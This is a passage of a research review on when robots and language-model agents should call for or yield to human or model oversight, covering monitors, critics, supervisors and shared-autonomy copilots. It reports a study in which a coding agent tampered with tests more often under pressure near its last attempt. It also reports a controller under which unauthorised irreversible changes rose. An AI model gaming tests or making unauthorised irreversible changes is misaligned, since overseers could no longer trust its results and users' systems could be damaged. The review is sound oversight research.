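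If that was the setting, one step lasted about 0.07 seconds and four steps about 0.27 seconds. A person waiting for a light to flash needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button, and drivers usually need several seconds to resume control of an automated car. Even a perfect warning four steps ahead would come too late for someone who had to look at the screen, work out what was happening and choose a move. The same warning might be enough for a supervisor who could pause the game, but pausing isn't possible with a car on a motorway.

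### Small errors instead of random ones

Random actions are a crude imitation of the mistakes that a trained robot makes. A robot that has learned to pick up a hammer is more likely to be a centimetre off than to fling its arm sideways. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore define criticality as the worst damage that a small error could do:

$$C_{\epsilon}(s)=\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon_j}\bar Q(s,a+\delta)-\bar Q(s,a)$$

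Here $a$ is the action that a human or other expert demonstrated, $\delta$ is an error added to it, and $\epsilon_j$ limits the size of the error in each direction of movement. Unlike an ordinary action value, $\bar Q$ is higher when the outcome is worse. To estimate $\bar Q$, the researchers trained a second network to find the small errors most likely to make the robot fail.

In a demonstration with a hammer, this measure peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. A slight misalignment at that point can make the hammer fall, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. The best-minus-mean value gap and the variance of action values both missed this phase and peaked during contact. Ciftci and colleagues point out that both measures average over actions the robot would never take and need accurate values for all of them.

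One demonstration is weak evidence, so Ciftci and colleagues also retrained robots with extra weight on the states that each measure rated as critical. With equal weights, the robots averaged a 48.5 per cent success rate across four simulated tasks. The average was 46.0 per cent when weighting by the value gap, 49.2 per cent by variance and 61.5 per cent by the new measure. The new measure brought no improvement on one task, inserting a peg. These results concern training. Using such scores to trigger a handover would be harder, because they were calculated around the expert's action, which a robot working alone doesn't have.

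Action entropy, a simple proxy for criticality, did better in *CARL* (2025), which estimates criticality for language-model agents by sampling what follows from a state. High-criticality states had clearly higher action entropy, so a trigger that fires at high entropy would tend to find them, while Huang and colleagues' low-entropy rule would tend to miss them.

### YRC-Bench: 23 methods for asking an expert

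Danesh and colleagues built a benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), in which an expert takes control, unlike in the tests above. A novice agent first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then gets harder or unfamiliar tasks and an expert it has never worked with. For example, a novice that learned to find a key and open a door on a 5 × 5 grid has to do the same on an 8 × 8 grid.

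The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies for sharing control. Some methods called the expert when the novice's confidence fell below a threshold. These methods measured confidence in five ways, including entropy and the margin between the two most likely actions. Others used a network trained to detect unfamiliar inputs. The simplest called the expert at random with a fixed probability.

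Setting a threshold is hard if the expert is absent during training. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation by using the trained novice as the expert and a weaker copy with less training as the novice. They kept the threshold that scored best in this simulation. This worked fairly well, as choosing the threshold on the real test tasks instead brought little improvement in most environments. However, they left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weaker copy, and the method had performed poorly in many of those.

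No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, perhaps partly because many were close variants of each other and split the wins. More worryingly, random requests were among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. A random rule can learn how often to call the expert but has no information about when. In the environments where it won, the confidence and novelty signals added nothing useful beyond the call rate.

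Danesh and colleagues also trained "oracle" rules by reinforcement learning, with access to the real expert and the test tasks. In 10 of the 19 environments, the oracles did much better than the best ordinary method. In a box-packing robot task, the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. The gaps were larger in the other four robot tasks. Ordinary signals came close to the oracles in three environments, including a grid world with lava, where fatal moves are easy to tell apart from safe ones.

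The researchers conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the oracles had more information as well as more flexible rules. In 15 environments, oracles that saw the raw scene did better than oracles that saw only the novice's internal features or action probabilities, which suggests that the novice's uncertainty didn't reflect some of what was visible in the scene. *INSIGHT* (2025) found a similar weakness in tests of robot models. Uncertainty signals usually predicted a need for help better than chance, but in unfamiliar conditions a statistical method for setting the threshold produced many false alarms and was barely more accurate than guessing.

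Later work supports learning the rule from experience. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded language-model agents for asking a human about real ambiguities, and they became better at choosing when to ask on new tasks. Agents trained only on database queries also improved on software engineering, and vice versa. That is encouraging, because training an agent separately for every kind of work would take a great deal of an expert's time.

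### Accurate alarms that cost more than they save

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested acting on the alarm, a step that Grushin and colleagues left out. They used two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. They saved the simulation's state every 8 or 10 steps and ran 128,340 branches from the saved states. In some branches the robot continued, and in others it first followed a fixed recovery script: freeze, let go of any object it was holding, pull back and try again.

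A saved state counted as recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of success from there. For one of the models, only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a recoverable state if the robot simply continued, compared with 33 if it used the script. But for a deliberately weakened version of the model, the script reduced the number from 51 of 87 failed attempts to 41. The value of an alarm therefore depends on the response to it as well as on the robot's state.

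Alarms also tended to come late. When the robot continued, every monitor tested raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the cases where the two times could be compared. The chance to recover often disappeared early, which makes this weaker evidence against the monitors. For the same model, random alarms also came too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

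The next calculation compared the savings and losses from stopping the robot and restarting the task after each alarm, measuring both in resets. A failed attempt wastes time equivalent to about 0.23 resets, so stopping it immediately saves at most that much. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded loses about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to be reset and repeat the work. One of the models failed in about 14 attempts out of 100. A detector that caught all 14 at the first step would save about 3.2 resets, and between two and three false alarms would cancel the saving. Even with this ideal detector, there would therefore be a net saving only if false alarms occurred in less than about 3 per cent of successful attempts. For the other model, which failed less often, the limit was between 2.0 and 2.4 per cent.

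No real monitor demonstrably beat never intervening on either of the two strong models. One that measured the time since the arm last made progress caught 88 per cent of the first model's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Alarms that late are worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1.0 per cent, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.3 per cent. Having its alarms trigger the recovery script instead of a reset reduced the extra cost but did not produce a clear gain. On weakened models, which failed more often, one monitor saved money in three of six tests. Alarms would also be easier to justify if a failure broke something instead of just wasting time.

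Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on five usual measures of detection and timing, but none on the cost calculation. One cause of the high pass rate was that every failed attempt ran until it timed out, so failures were longer than successes. A score based only on how long an attempt had lasted reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers looked only at an early part of each attempt, the progress monitor's AUROC dropped from 0.979 to 0.637.

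### What simulated experts leave out

The experts in YRC-Bench are programs. In the grid worlds and video games, they are agents trained on the test tasks themselves, and in the robot tasks they follow rules written for those tasks. They take over instantly, already know the situation, never tire and can alternate with the novice at every step. The score includes no penalty for switching. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not capture human variability and bias, and that the burden of asking for help can change over time.

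These simplifications inflate the benefit of a handover. They also favour triggers that make many brief requests at the last moment over triggers that fire earlier but less precisely, which a person might need.

A partial remedy is to base the simulated helper on real people. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) used models of expert and novice users to test a robot exploring an area. With either kind of user, the robot explored more ground and made more progress per alert when it used a learned rule than when it used a threshold. Such models can represent how skilled people are, but they less reliably predict how the same people would respond if a new trigger interrupted them twice as often.

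## Replays of language-model agents with and without an intervention

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command, code or a message to a customer. If its environment is software, researchers can restore that environment to an earlier step and run the agent again from there, once with help and once without. Several groups did this in 2026. Their results come closer than most earlier tests to measuring the benefit of a handover, because both runs start from the same moment.

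In nearly all of these tests, however, the help comes from another model or a scripted message. The tests can therefore show whether a trigger fires at good moments for that kind of help, but not how well a person would respond to the same request.

The comparison also needs a control, because language models behave partly at random and an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. *ReplayRCA* therefore compares two sets of five continuations from the same step. One set starts with a replacement action, $a_{\text{new}}$. The other is a placebo, which starts with the agent's original action, $a_{\text{old}}$. If $n(a)$ is the number of successes out of five after action $a$, the estimated effect of the replacement is

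$$\frac{n(a_{\text{new}})-n(a_{\text{old}})}{5}$$

When the researchers repeated the agent's own action at random steps of failed runs, the agent succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. Without this placebo for comparison, they would have credited a helper with those successes even if it had changed nothing.

### Finding failing runs and finding the right step

The largest of these experiments is in *From Uncertainty to Action*. Two language models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted 932 tasks, for a total of 1,864 runs. The tasks involved writing code to operate simulated apps, doing household chores in a text-based game, and shopping in a simulated online store. The researchers returned to every step of every run except the last and tried four kinds of help:

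- a reflection on progress, written by the agent's own model
- a critique from a checker that had inspected a copy of the environment
- a next action chosen by a stronger model
- advice from a model with notes on the agent's past failures

After receiving the help, the agent continued by itself. This produced about 82,000 continuations. The effect of help $m$ at step $t$ of a run $\tau$ is the change in the final score:

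$$\Delta_m(\tau,t)=S(\tau^{m,t})-S(\tau)$$

The researchers compared these effects with 14 uncertainty signals calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. On the app tasks, a classifier that used all 14 signals over a whole run detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

The signals were much worse at showing where to help. Within each failed run, the researchers ranked the steps by each signal and by the measured gain from the advice based on past failures. The best signal had a median rank correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Every signal had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

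That best signal was P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own step being correct. It was the most consistent guide to where help worked. But it was among the weakest signals at detecting failure in Gemma's runs, and in Qwen's its AUROC was 0.44, worse than chance. A designer choosing a signal by how well it detects failures would have rejected P(True).

The agent's mistakes were also a poor guide to when to help. In runs that help could save, the first error a judge identified usually came in the last third of the run, while help was most valuable in the middle. Help was also less valuable at steps judged incorrect than at steps judged correct.

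The best step for intervening also depended on the helper. Results for the four kinds of help were moderately correlated on which runs could be saved (0.17 to 0.66), but barely correlated on the best step (0.02 to 0.19). A trigger tuned with one helper may therefore request help at poor moments for another, and a person probably differs from all four programs more than they differ from each other.

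Help could also harm runs that were going well. When given at a random step of a successful app task, it lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. A successful run scores 1, so Qwen lost up to a third of its successes. Some of this loss may come from rerunning the agent, since a run that succeeded by luck can fail when repeated.

### When interventions do more harm than good

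Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for whether a monitor is worth using. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help. Let $r$ be the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$pr-(1-p)d$$

This is positive when $pr > d - pd$, or

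$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

If $r$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.1, the break-even failure rate is 0.25. At that rate, the agent would fail 25 of 100 tasks, and the monitor would on average rescue 7.5 of them and spoil 7.5 of the other 75. If the agent failed 40 tasks, the monitor would rescue 12 and spoil 6, and if it failed 10, the monitor would rescue 3 and spoil 9.

The gain $pr-(1-p)d$ from a handover leaves out the cost of the helper's time. If that cost is $c$ per task, the break-even rate rises to $(d+c)/(r+d)$. For a perfect helper, who rescues every failure and spoils nothing, the break-even rule becomes Chow's rule.

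The condition applies to a whole set of tasks. To use it at a single moment, a designer would need the recovery and disruption rates for similar moments, and these rates could vary from moment to moment as much as the risk of failure does.

Vasudev and colleagues tested a small language model as a critic that predicted failure after each action. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 steps from tasks it hadn't seen. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 per cent, the system either undid the action and let the agent retry, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. They tried each response with and without a correction to the critic's calibration. The table shows the success rate without the critic, then the rate for the best of the four versions.

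| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B (%) | GLM-4.7 (%) | MiniMax-M2.1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA: questions that combine several facts | 57.0 → 54.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 64.0 → 38.5 |
| GAIA: research and other assistant tasks | 18.9 → 14.5 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 46.7 → 16.7 |
| ALFWorld: household chores in text | 5.8 → 8.6 | 14.7 → 15.8 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

The critic helped only slightly, and only on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed. On HotPotQA, all the losses came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, Qwen correctly gave "Gweilo" as a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. After three interventions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed. MiniMax often used up its steps without answering, and its share of unanswered HotPotQA questions rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent.

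Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy, but in their data accuracy also seems to matter a good deal. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without help, but the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 questions that Qwen would have got right. The critic raised these many false alarms despite an AUROC of 0.94. They also calculated that if the critic had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, MiniMax would have scored 68.0 per cent on HotPotQA instead of 38.5. That would have been a gain of 4 points over its score without the critic, rather than a large loss.

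Running the agent twice and keeping the better attempt would have gained more, between 6.7 and 11.0 points, if it were always possible to tell which attempt was better. An agent can use this method to answer a question, but not to send a payment.

### A monitor that helped coding agents

The results were better for HiSentinel, a small monitor that Zhao, Li and colleagues built for software-repair agents (*Learning When and How to Intervene*, 2026). Before each action runs, the monitor allows it, sends it back with a suggested correction, or pauses to ask a human for missing information or permission.

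Zhao and colleagues trained the monitor on 5,680 decision points. A larger model, GPT-5.5, labelled most of them after seeing what happened next, and human auditors rejected about a quarter of the interventions it proposed. Nobody ran the alternative, so the labels are judgements made in hindsight. In use, the monitor sees only the task, the history and the proposed action.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the monitor, the agent Qwen3-Coder solved 44 per cent of 50 tasks, up from 30 per cent. On 100 tasks with important details removed, it solved 33 per cent, up from 23 per cent. A stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved less, from 60 to 66 per cent on the 50 tasks and from 58 to 61 per cent on the 100.

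The counts of rescued and spoiled tasks give the break-even rate for this monitor and for SWE-PRM, a competing monitor that comments every five steps. The table also includes two cases from Vasudev and colleagues.

| Agent, tasks and monitor | Failure rate without help | Recovery rate $r$ | Disruption rate $d$ | Break-even failure rate | Change in success (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
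| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA, critic | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.53 | −4 |
| Qwen-3-8B, household pilot, critic | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.82 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 50 coding tasks, SWE-PRM | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −10 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 50 coding tasks, HiSentinel | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.23 | +14 |

The same agent on the same tasks gained from one monitor and lost from the other, so the rates depend on both the agent and the monitor. The last two columns must agree in sign because both come from the same runs. The condition is a prediction only if the rates come from a separate pilot, as they did for the household tasks. The pilot's success was modest evidence because the agent completed only about five of the 50 tasks, leaving very few cases for estimating the disruption rate.

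HiSentinel intervened 242 times in the 50 tasks. A review using only the information available to the monitor at the time rated 109 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. A coding agent can often disregard an unnecessary correction with little effect on its work. But a person who had to handle every intervention would be interrupted almost five times per task, more than half the time with no benefit.

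The gain was also fragile. Zhao and colleagues stored and reused some of the monitor's calculations between steps, which should not affect its decisions. But this introduced tiny numerical differences that changed 13 of 896 decisions on identical inputs, and the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22.

Checking actions before they run may matter because software failures often become visible late. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16.

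### Training a monitor on the value of help

A monitor can also learn the effect of an intervention directly. *From Uncertainty to Action* introduces one called VoS, short for "value of steering", trained on the measured effects from its replays. For each step, it estimates

$$V_m(\tau,t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_m(\tau,t)\mid u_1,\dots,u_T\big]$$

where $u_1,\dots,u_T$ are the uncertainty signals seen so far, or those of the whole run if the monitor works afterwards. It intervenes only if the estimated value reaches a threshold. The designers set the threshold so that the monitor would disturb only a limited share of successful training runs, between 5 and 30 per cent.

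VoS raised scores in all 12 combinations of agent, task type and timing, by 7.8 points on average. It beat the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 of the 12. Qwen gained most on household tasks, rising from 52.5 to 78.4 per cent, when the monitor could inspect a finished run and go back to any step. When the monitor had to decide during the run, as a handover usually requires, the score was 71.1 per cent, only slightly above the 69.0 per cent from intervening once in every run. On the app tasks, intervening in every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it by about 1.

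Some of these gains came from having a second attempt. For Gemma on household tasks, the gain from going back after a run was 10.7 points, or 5.0 after subtracting the effect of rerunning from the same step without a message. VoS still came first in 10 of the 12 combinations after this correction.

The researchers also trained the same monitor to predict failure instead of the value of help. Gemma completed 69.0 per cent of the app tasks alone. When the monitor could go back after a run, Gemma completed 69.3 per cent with the version trained on failures and 73.4 per cent with the version trained on the measured effects of help. When the monitor acted during a run, the figures were 72.5 and 73.6 per cent. This supports treating the risk of failure and the benefit of help as separate quantities, though the second version's advantage was larger when there was no time pressure.

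To learn this, designers would have to run thousands of continuations for each agent, type of task and kind of help. Replays with human helpers on that scale would be impractical.

### Labels that change when researchers repeat the replay

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used replays to train a controller that chooses between four kinds of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. They ran the replays in ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone. At each of 1,036 decision points, they tried every permitted kind of action and scored each result as task success minus penalties for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible changes.

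They ran each option once, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off. When they repeated the labelling to get three sets of results, the best action still changed at 345 of 725 shared decision points, or 48 per cent. Many labels that appeared to mark the right moment to ask were therefore partly due to chance in a single run.

This kind of noise limits how well any signal can appear to perform. If a second measurement would rank the steps in a run differently, even a perfect signal would correlate poorly with the measured ranking. The correlation of 0.15 in *From Uncertainty to Action* may therefore understate how informative the signals are, although the learned monitor's gains show that its labels were not just noise. Averaging over several continuations reduces the noise, but slowly. With five continuations, as in *ReplayRCA*, the standard error of the success rate from a single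 moment can still be as large as 22 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also found that their controller did harm when it intervened too often. It overrode the agent at 93 per cent of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23 per cent of decision points, and the score rose to 0.034 above the unaided agent's.

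The improvement may come more from the stopping rule than from good choices about when to intervene. A fixed schedule of actions with a similar number of overrides did not do clearly worse. The higher score also did not mean safer behaviour, because unauthorised irreversible changes became more common in every setting where the researchers reported them separately.

### One chance to stop an irreversible action

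*ReplayRCA* includes a test that is closer to a supervisor's job. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop while a second model supervises it. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task is finished, the supervisor can let the action go ahead or replace it with another. It can intervene only once per run and doesn't know whether the run will fail. The test used 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success, with about 17 decision points per run.

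| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain on failing runs (points) | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

Every supervisor intervened in almost all the failing runs, so their gains differ mainly because of when they stepped in and what they did. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted all 62 failing runs and few successful ones, yet had the smallest gain. When the researchers showed it the same runs afterwards and told it that those runs had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points.

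This supervisor tended to use its single intervention early. In 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, but left the later decision to the agent, which could then repeat its mistake. The other supervisors did this in 41 to 48 per cent of cases and more often redid the faulty action. A supervisor that can explain a failure afterwards may still be poor at choosing when to intervene to prevent it, although the gap was statistically significant for only one of the four models that did both tests.

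Interruptions did no measurable harm to successful runs here, unlike in the experiments with critics and advice. This may be partly because the researchers kept only failures that rarely succeeded on a replay and successes that nearly always did. That left out the borderline runs, where an interruption could most easily have caused a failure. The supervisors also look better than they would if failures were rarer, because 71 per cent of the runs were heading for failure. If only 5 runs in 100 were, a supervisor with GPT-6 Luna's false-alarm rate would interrupt about 30 good runs to catch those 5.

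### Stated confidence

The simplest trigger is the agent's stated confidence. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Gemma reported 100 per cent confidence at 86 per cent of its steps on the app tasks, so a threshold could not distinguish between most steps. A monitor that used only this number gained at most about a third as much as VoS.

Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that only counted steps. As in the tests with simulated robot arms, the length of a run can be a strong warning sign by itself.

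Liu and colleagues compared several rules for choosing whether to ask, search or act. Rules based on stated confidence or on the entropy of the model's output did slightly worse than always taking the single best kind of action. A confidence rule that took penalties into account did about as well as that fixed choice. Asking the user at every opportunity did far worse, because the score penalizes taking up even a simulated user's time.

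A correction to confidence scores that is fitted to one kind of task may not suit another. Vasudev and colleagues recalibrated their critic on questions and then used it for household tasks, where it intervened too rarely and helped Qwen less than the uncorrected critic did.

### Reviewing at random

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid the need to restore the environment by tossing a coin at every decision. Each time an agent proposes to use a tool, such as one that cancels an order, there is an even chance that a reviewer will check the proposal first. The reviewer can approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The effect of a review, given the history $h$, is

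$$b(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid h\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ is the final outcome if this proposal gets a review and $Y(0)$ is the outcome if it doesn't. No single run shows both, but the coin makes the two groups comparable on average. In its simplest form, the estimate for a type of action is the success rate after reviewed proposals minus the rate after unreviewed ones.

The effect of a review depends on whether later reviews follow, because a later one may catch an error that the first would have caught. Sawarni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of a review with no later reviews, and the gain from a policy of always reviewing one type of action. These estimates require assumptions about how the effect varies with the history. To check them, the researchers tested nine such policies in 456 new runs each. The estimates and the new runs both showed a gain for every policy,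 and their confidence intervals overlapped in each case.

The reviewer in these experiments was GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model than the agents it checked. In a simulated shop, reviews helped the small model GPT-5 nano when it proposed cancelling orders or changing items, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing requests for information had almost no effect on average, though reviewing requests for account details helped.

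On ToolSandbox, reviews of GPT-5 nano's time and calculation tools raised the score by 1.8 points out of 100 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool that converts a date into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of tools without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some apparent effects may be due to chance. They suggest confirming the promising effects in separate trials.

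The same method can show when an agent is easiest to push into breaking rules. Sawarni and colleagues gave a coding agent six attempts at each problem and sometimes followed a failed attempt with a message encouraging it to tamper with the tests. The message raised the rate of rule-breaking by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when only one attempt remained. An agent under pressure near its last attempt may therefore need closer review than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

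The coin toss requires no saved states, so researchers could use it with human reviewers on live tasks, as long as it is acceptable to skip some reviews at random. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in a success rate near 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 1,600 reviewed proposals and as many unreviewed ones for one type of action. At two minutes per review, that would take reviewers over 50 hours. Researchers would need more proposals if several came from the same run.

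## Experiments in which people share or take control of a robot

In most of the replays with language-model agents, the helper was another program. Experiments with people can show what a person adds. Fully measuring the benefit of a handover requires comparing the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same task, but only some of these experiments do so.

### Taking over in states that look important

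In two online studies, Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing a policy's critical states helps people judge when to take control. In the first, 72 participants looked at six still images from Pong and agreed that the player's move was critical in only two of them. They then learned about a policy, either from its win rate (95 per cent) or from a set of critical states that showed its move in each. The researchers built these sets by hand so that each contained at most one kind of error, such as a missing critical state or a wrong move. Finally, participants said whether they would take control in each of the six images.

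Almost half of the participants who saw a fully correct set (only five or six people in a group of about 12) chose to take over in a critical state, although they had just seen the policy make the right move in a similar one. Seeing a wrong move made participants clearly more likely to take over, while missing or unnecessary critical states had a weak effect that may be due to chance. Participants seem to have responded mainly to how important the state looked and less to whether the policy was likely to fail there, which is also a fault of triggers based on the value gap.

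In the second study, 60 participants judged two policies for steering a simulated car. One had much less training and failed in a few simple traffic situations, but its overall crash rate was similar, at one per 640 steps compared with one per 700 for the better policy. One group of participants saw each policy in ten of its critical states, another saw it in ten random states, and a third saw it in a one-minute drive. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one.

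That group was also less willing than the other two to take over from either policy, including the worse one. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because nobody actually took control. Participants rated their willingness on a five-point scale while looking at still images, with no time pressure and no outcome. Some of the crashes were also unavoidable, even for a person with the same controls, because the car could only steer and kept catching up with slower traffic.

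### Using action values to overrule the person

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine both influence the actions of one robot. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used action values to decide when a machine "copilot" should overrule a human pilot. Here the value gap moves control towards the machine. An action $a$ is acceptable if

$$Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)\;\le\;\alpha\,\big[Q(s,a^*)-\min_{a'}Q(s,a')\big]$$

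where $a^*$ is the best action by the copilot's estimate. The copilot then takes whichever acceptable action is closest to the pilot's. If the tolerance $\alpha$ is 0, the copilot always takes its own best action. If $\alpha$ is 1, the pilot's action always stands.

The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst action values, so the pilot's action may lose up to a fixed share of that gap. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but the copilot can overrule a person over a trivial loss and accept a large one when more is at stake. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, for example, the copilot accepts an action worth 70 if the best is worth 100 and the worst 0, but rejects one worth 99.5 if the best is worth 100 and the worst 99.

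Reddy and colleagues tested the rule with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The human pilot could see the flags, but the AI copilot had to infer the landing site from the pilot's commands. Each person flew 30 landings alone and 30 with the copilot, with $\alpha$ at 0.6 while they were pressing keys. Every participant succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot. The pairs succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often.

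In tests with simulated pilots, the copilot alone landed at the right place in 2.6 per cent of attempts and crashed in 15.6 per cent. A simulated pilot with slow reactions, also flying alone, succeeded in 15 per cent and crashed in 75 per cent. Together they succeeded in 28.7 per cent and crashed in 18.6 per cent. The pilot provided the destination and the copilot kept the flight stable, so comparing their overall performance to see which is better would miss most of the gain.

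In a second experiment, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing an object, such as a red chair, that only they knew about. The person and copilot together again succeeded more often than either alone. But this did not really test the value rule, because the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 whenever the person pressed a key, giving the person full control, and to 0 otherwise, giving the copilot full control. People usually turned the camera towards the object first and then left the landing to the copilot, so in effect they started the handover themselves.

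### Helping only when every goal favours it

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, argued that a copilot that adjusts every action takes away too much control. Their copilot replaces the pilot's action $a_p$ with its own action $a_c$ only if

$$Q(s,a_c\mid g) > Q(s,a_p\mid g)\quad\text{for every possible goal } g$$

This version of Lunar Lander has nine possible landing sites. The copilot steps in only when the pilot's action would be a mistake for all nine, such as a burst of thrust that would flip the craft over. If a sideways push is a mistake for eight sites but right for the ninth, the pilot keeps control, because the ninth may be the target. The rule needs no tolerance setting. It also approximates the benefit of a handover better than a value gap does, because it compares what the person is about to do with what the machine would do instead.

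Eight people played 90 rounds under each of three conditions, without knowing which condition they were in.

| | Landed on target (%) | Crashed (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Landed elsewhere (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 14.0 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Copilot adjusts every action | 68.2 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Copilot steps in selectively | 91.7 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Participants also found selective help easier to use than constant help and felt more in control, but they crashed more than twice as often with selective help. If running out of time and landing elsewhere both score zero, selective help is better only when the penalty for a crash is less than about five times the reward for a successful landing, which is reasonable in a game but not for an aircraft with people on board.

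The participants were poor pilots, so a copilot could improve their results a lot. With a simulated expert pilot that always landed on target, the selective copilot kept the success rate at 100 per cent, while the constant copilot lowered it to 93.3 per cent. The selective copilot also took its action values from an expert program that had mastered the game with the landing site visible, and few real tasks offer such a reliable source.

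Later work applies shared autonomy to large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In a demonstration in *Assistron* (2026), such a model ran the robot alone for over half of the task, and a person stepped in for the parts it handled badly, such as positioning a pen above a cup. The system in *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) uses uncertainty and confidence cues to choose between the driver's plan and the car's. The researchers wrote the human plans for its 40 test scenarios in advance, making each one correct or incorrect. The tests therefore show whether the system picks the better plan, but not how often real drivers would have one.

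*SAPS* (2026) cites a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred to keep control even if it meant doing the task less well. For these people, the benefit formula would need to include the value of having control as well as the value of the outcome.

### ThriftyDAgger's rule for calling and handing back

In ThriftyDAgger, control moves the other way, from the robot to a person. Hoque and colleagues have the robot call for help if either novelty or risk is too high:

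$$\mathrm{Novelty}(s)>\delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{Risk}(s,a_r)>\beta_h$$

where $a_r$ is the action the robot intends to take. The person keeps control until two conditions both hold:

$$\|a_r-a_h\|^2<\delta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Risk}(s,a_r)<\beta_r$$

Once the person has control, their action $a_h$ is available, so the method can check directly whether the robot would take a similar action.

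The threshold for handing control back to the robot is stricter than the one for calling a human. With a request budget of 1 per cent, the robot calls when its estimated risk exceeds $\beta_h$, the 99th percentile of its past estimates, and regains control only when the risk falls below $\beta_r$, their median. With a single threshold, a robot whose risk hovered around that level could call, regain control and call again within a few steps.

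The novelty and risk thresholds are each set to trigger a switch in 1 per cent of steps, so the total can approach 2 per cent. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a cylinder, novelty triggered a switch in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent.

### Three robots and a card game

Ten people aged 18 to 37 supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests for help, they played a card-matching memory game. When a robot needed help, a chime sounded, and the person switched screens and steered the robot with a keyboard. Robots that requested help while the person was busy waited in a queue.

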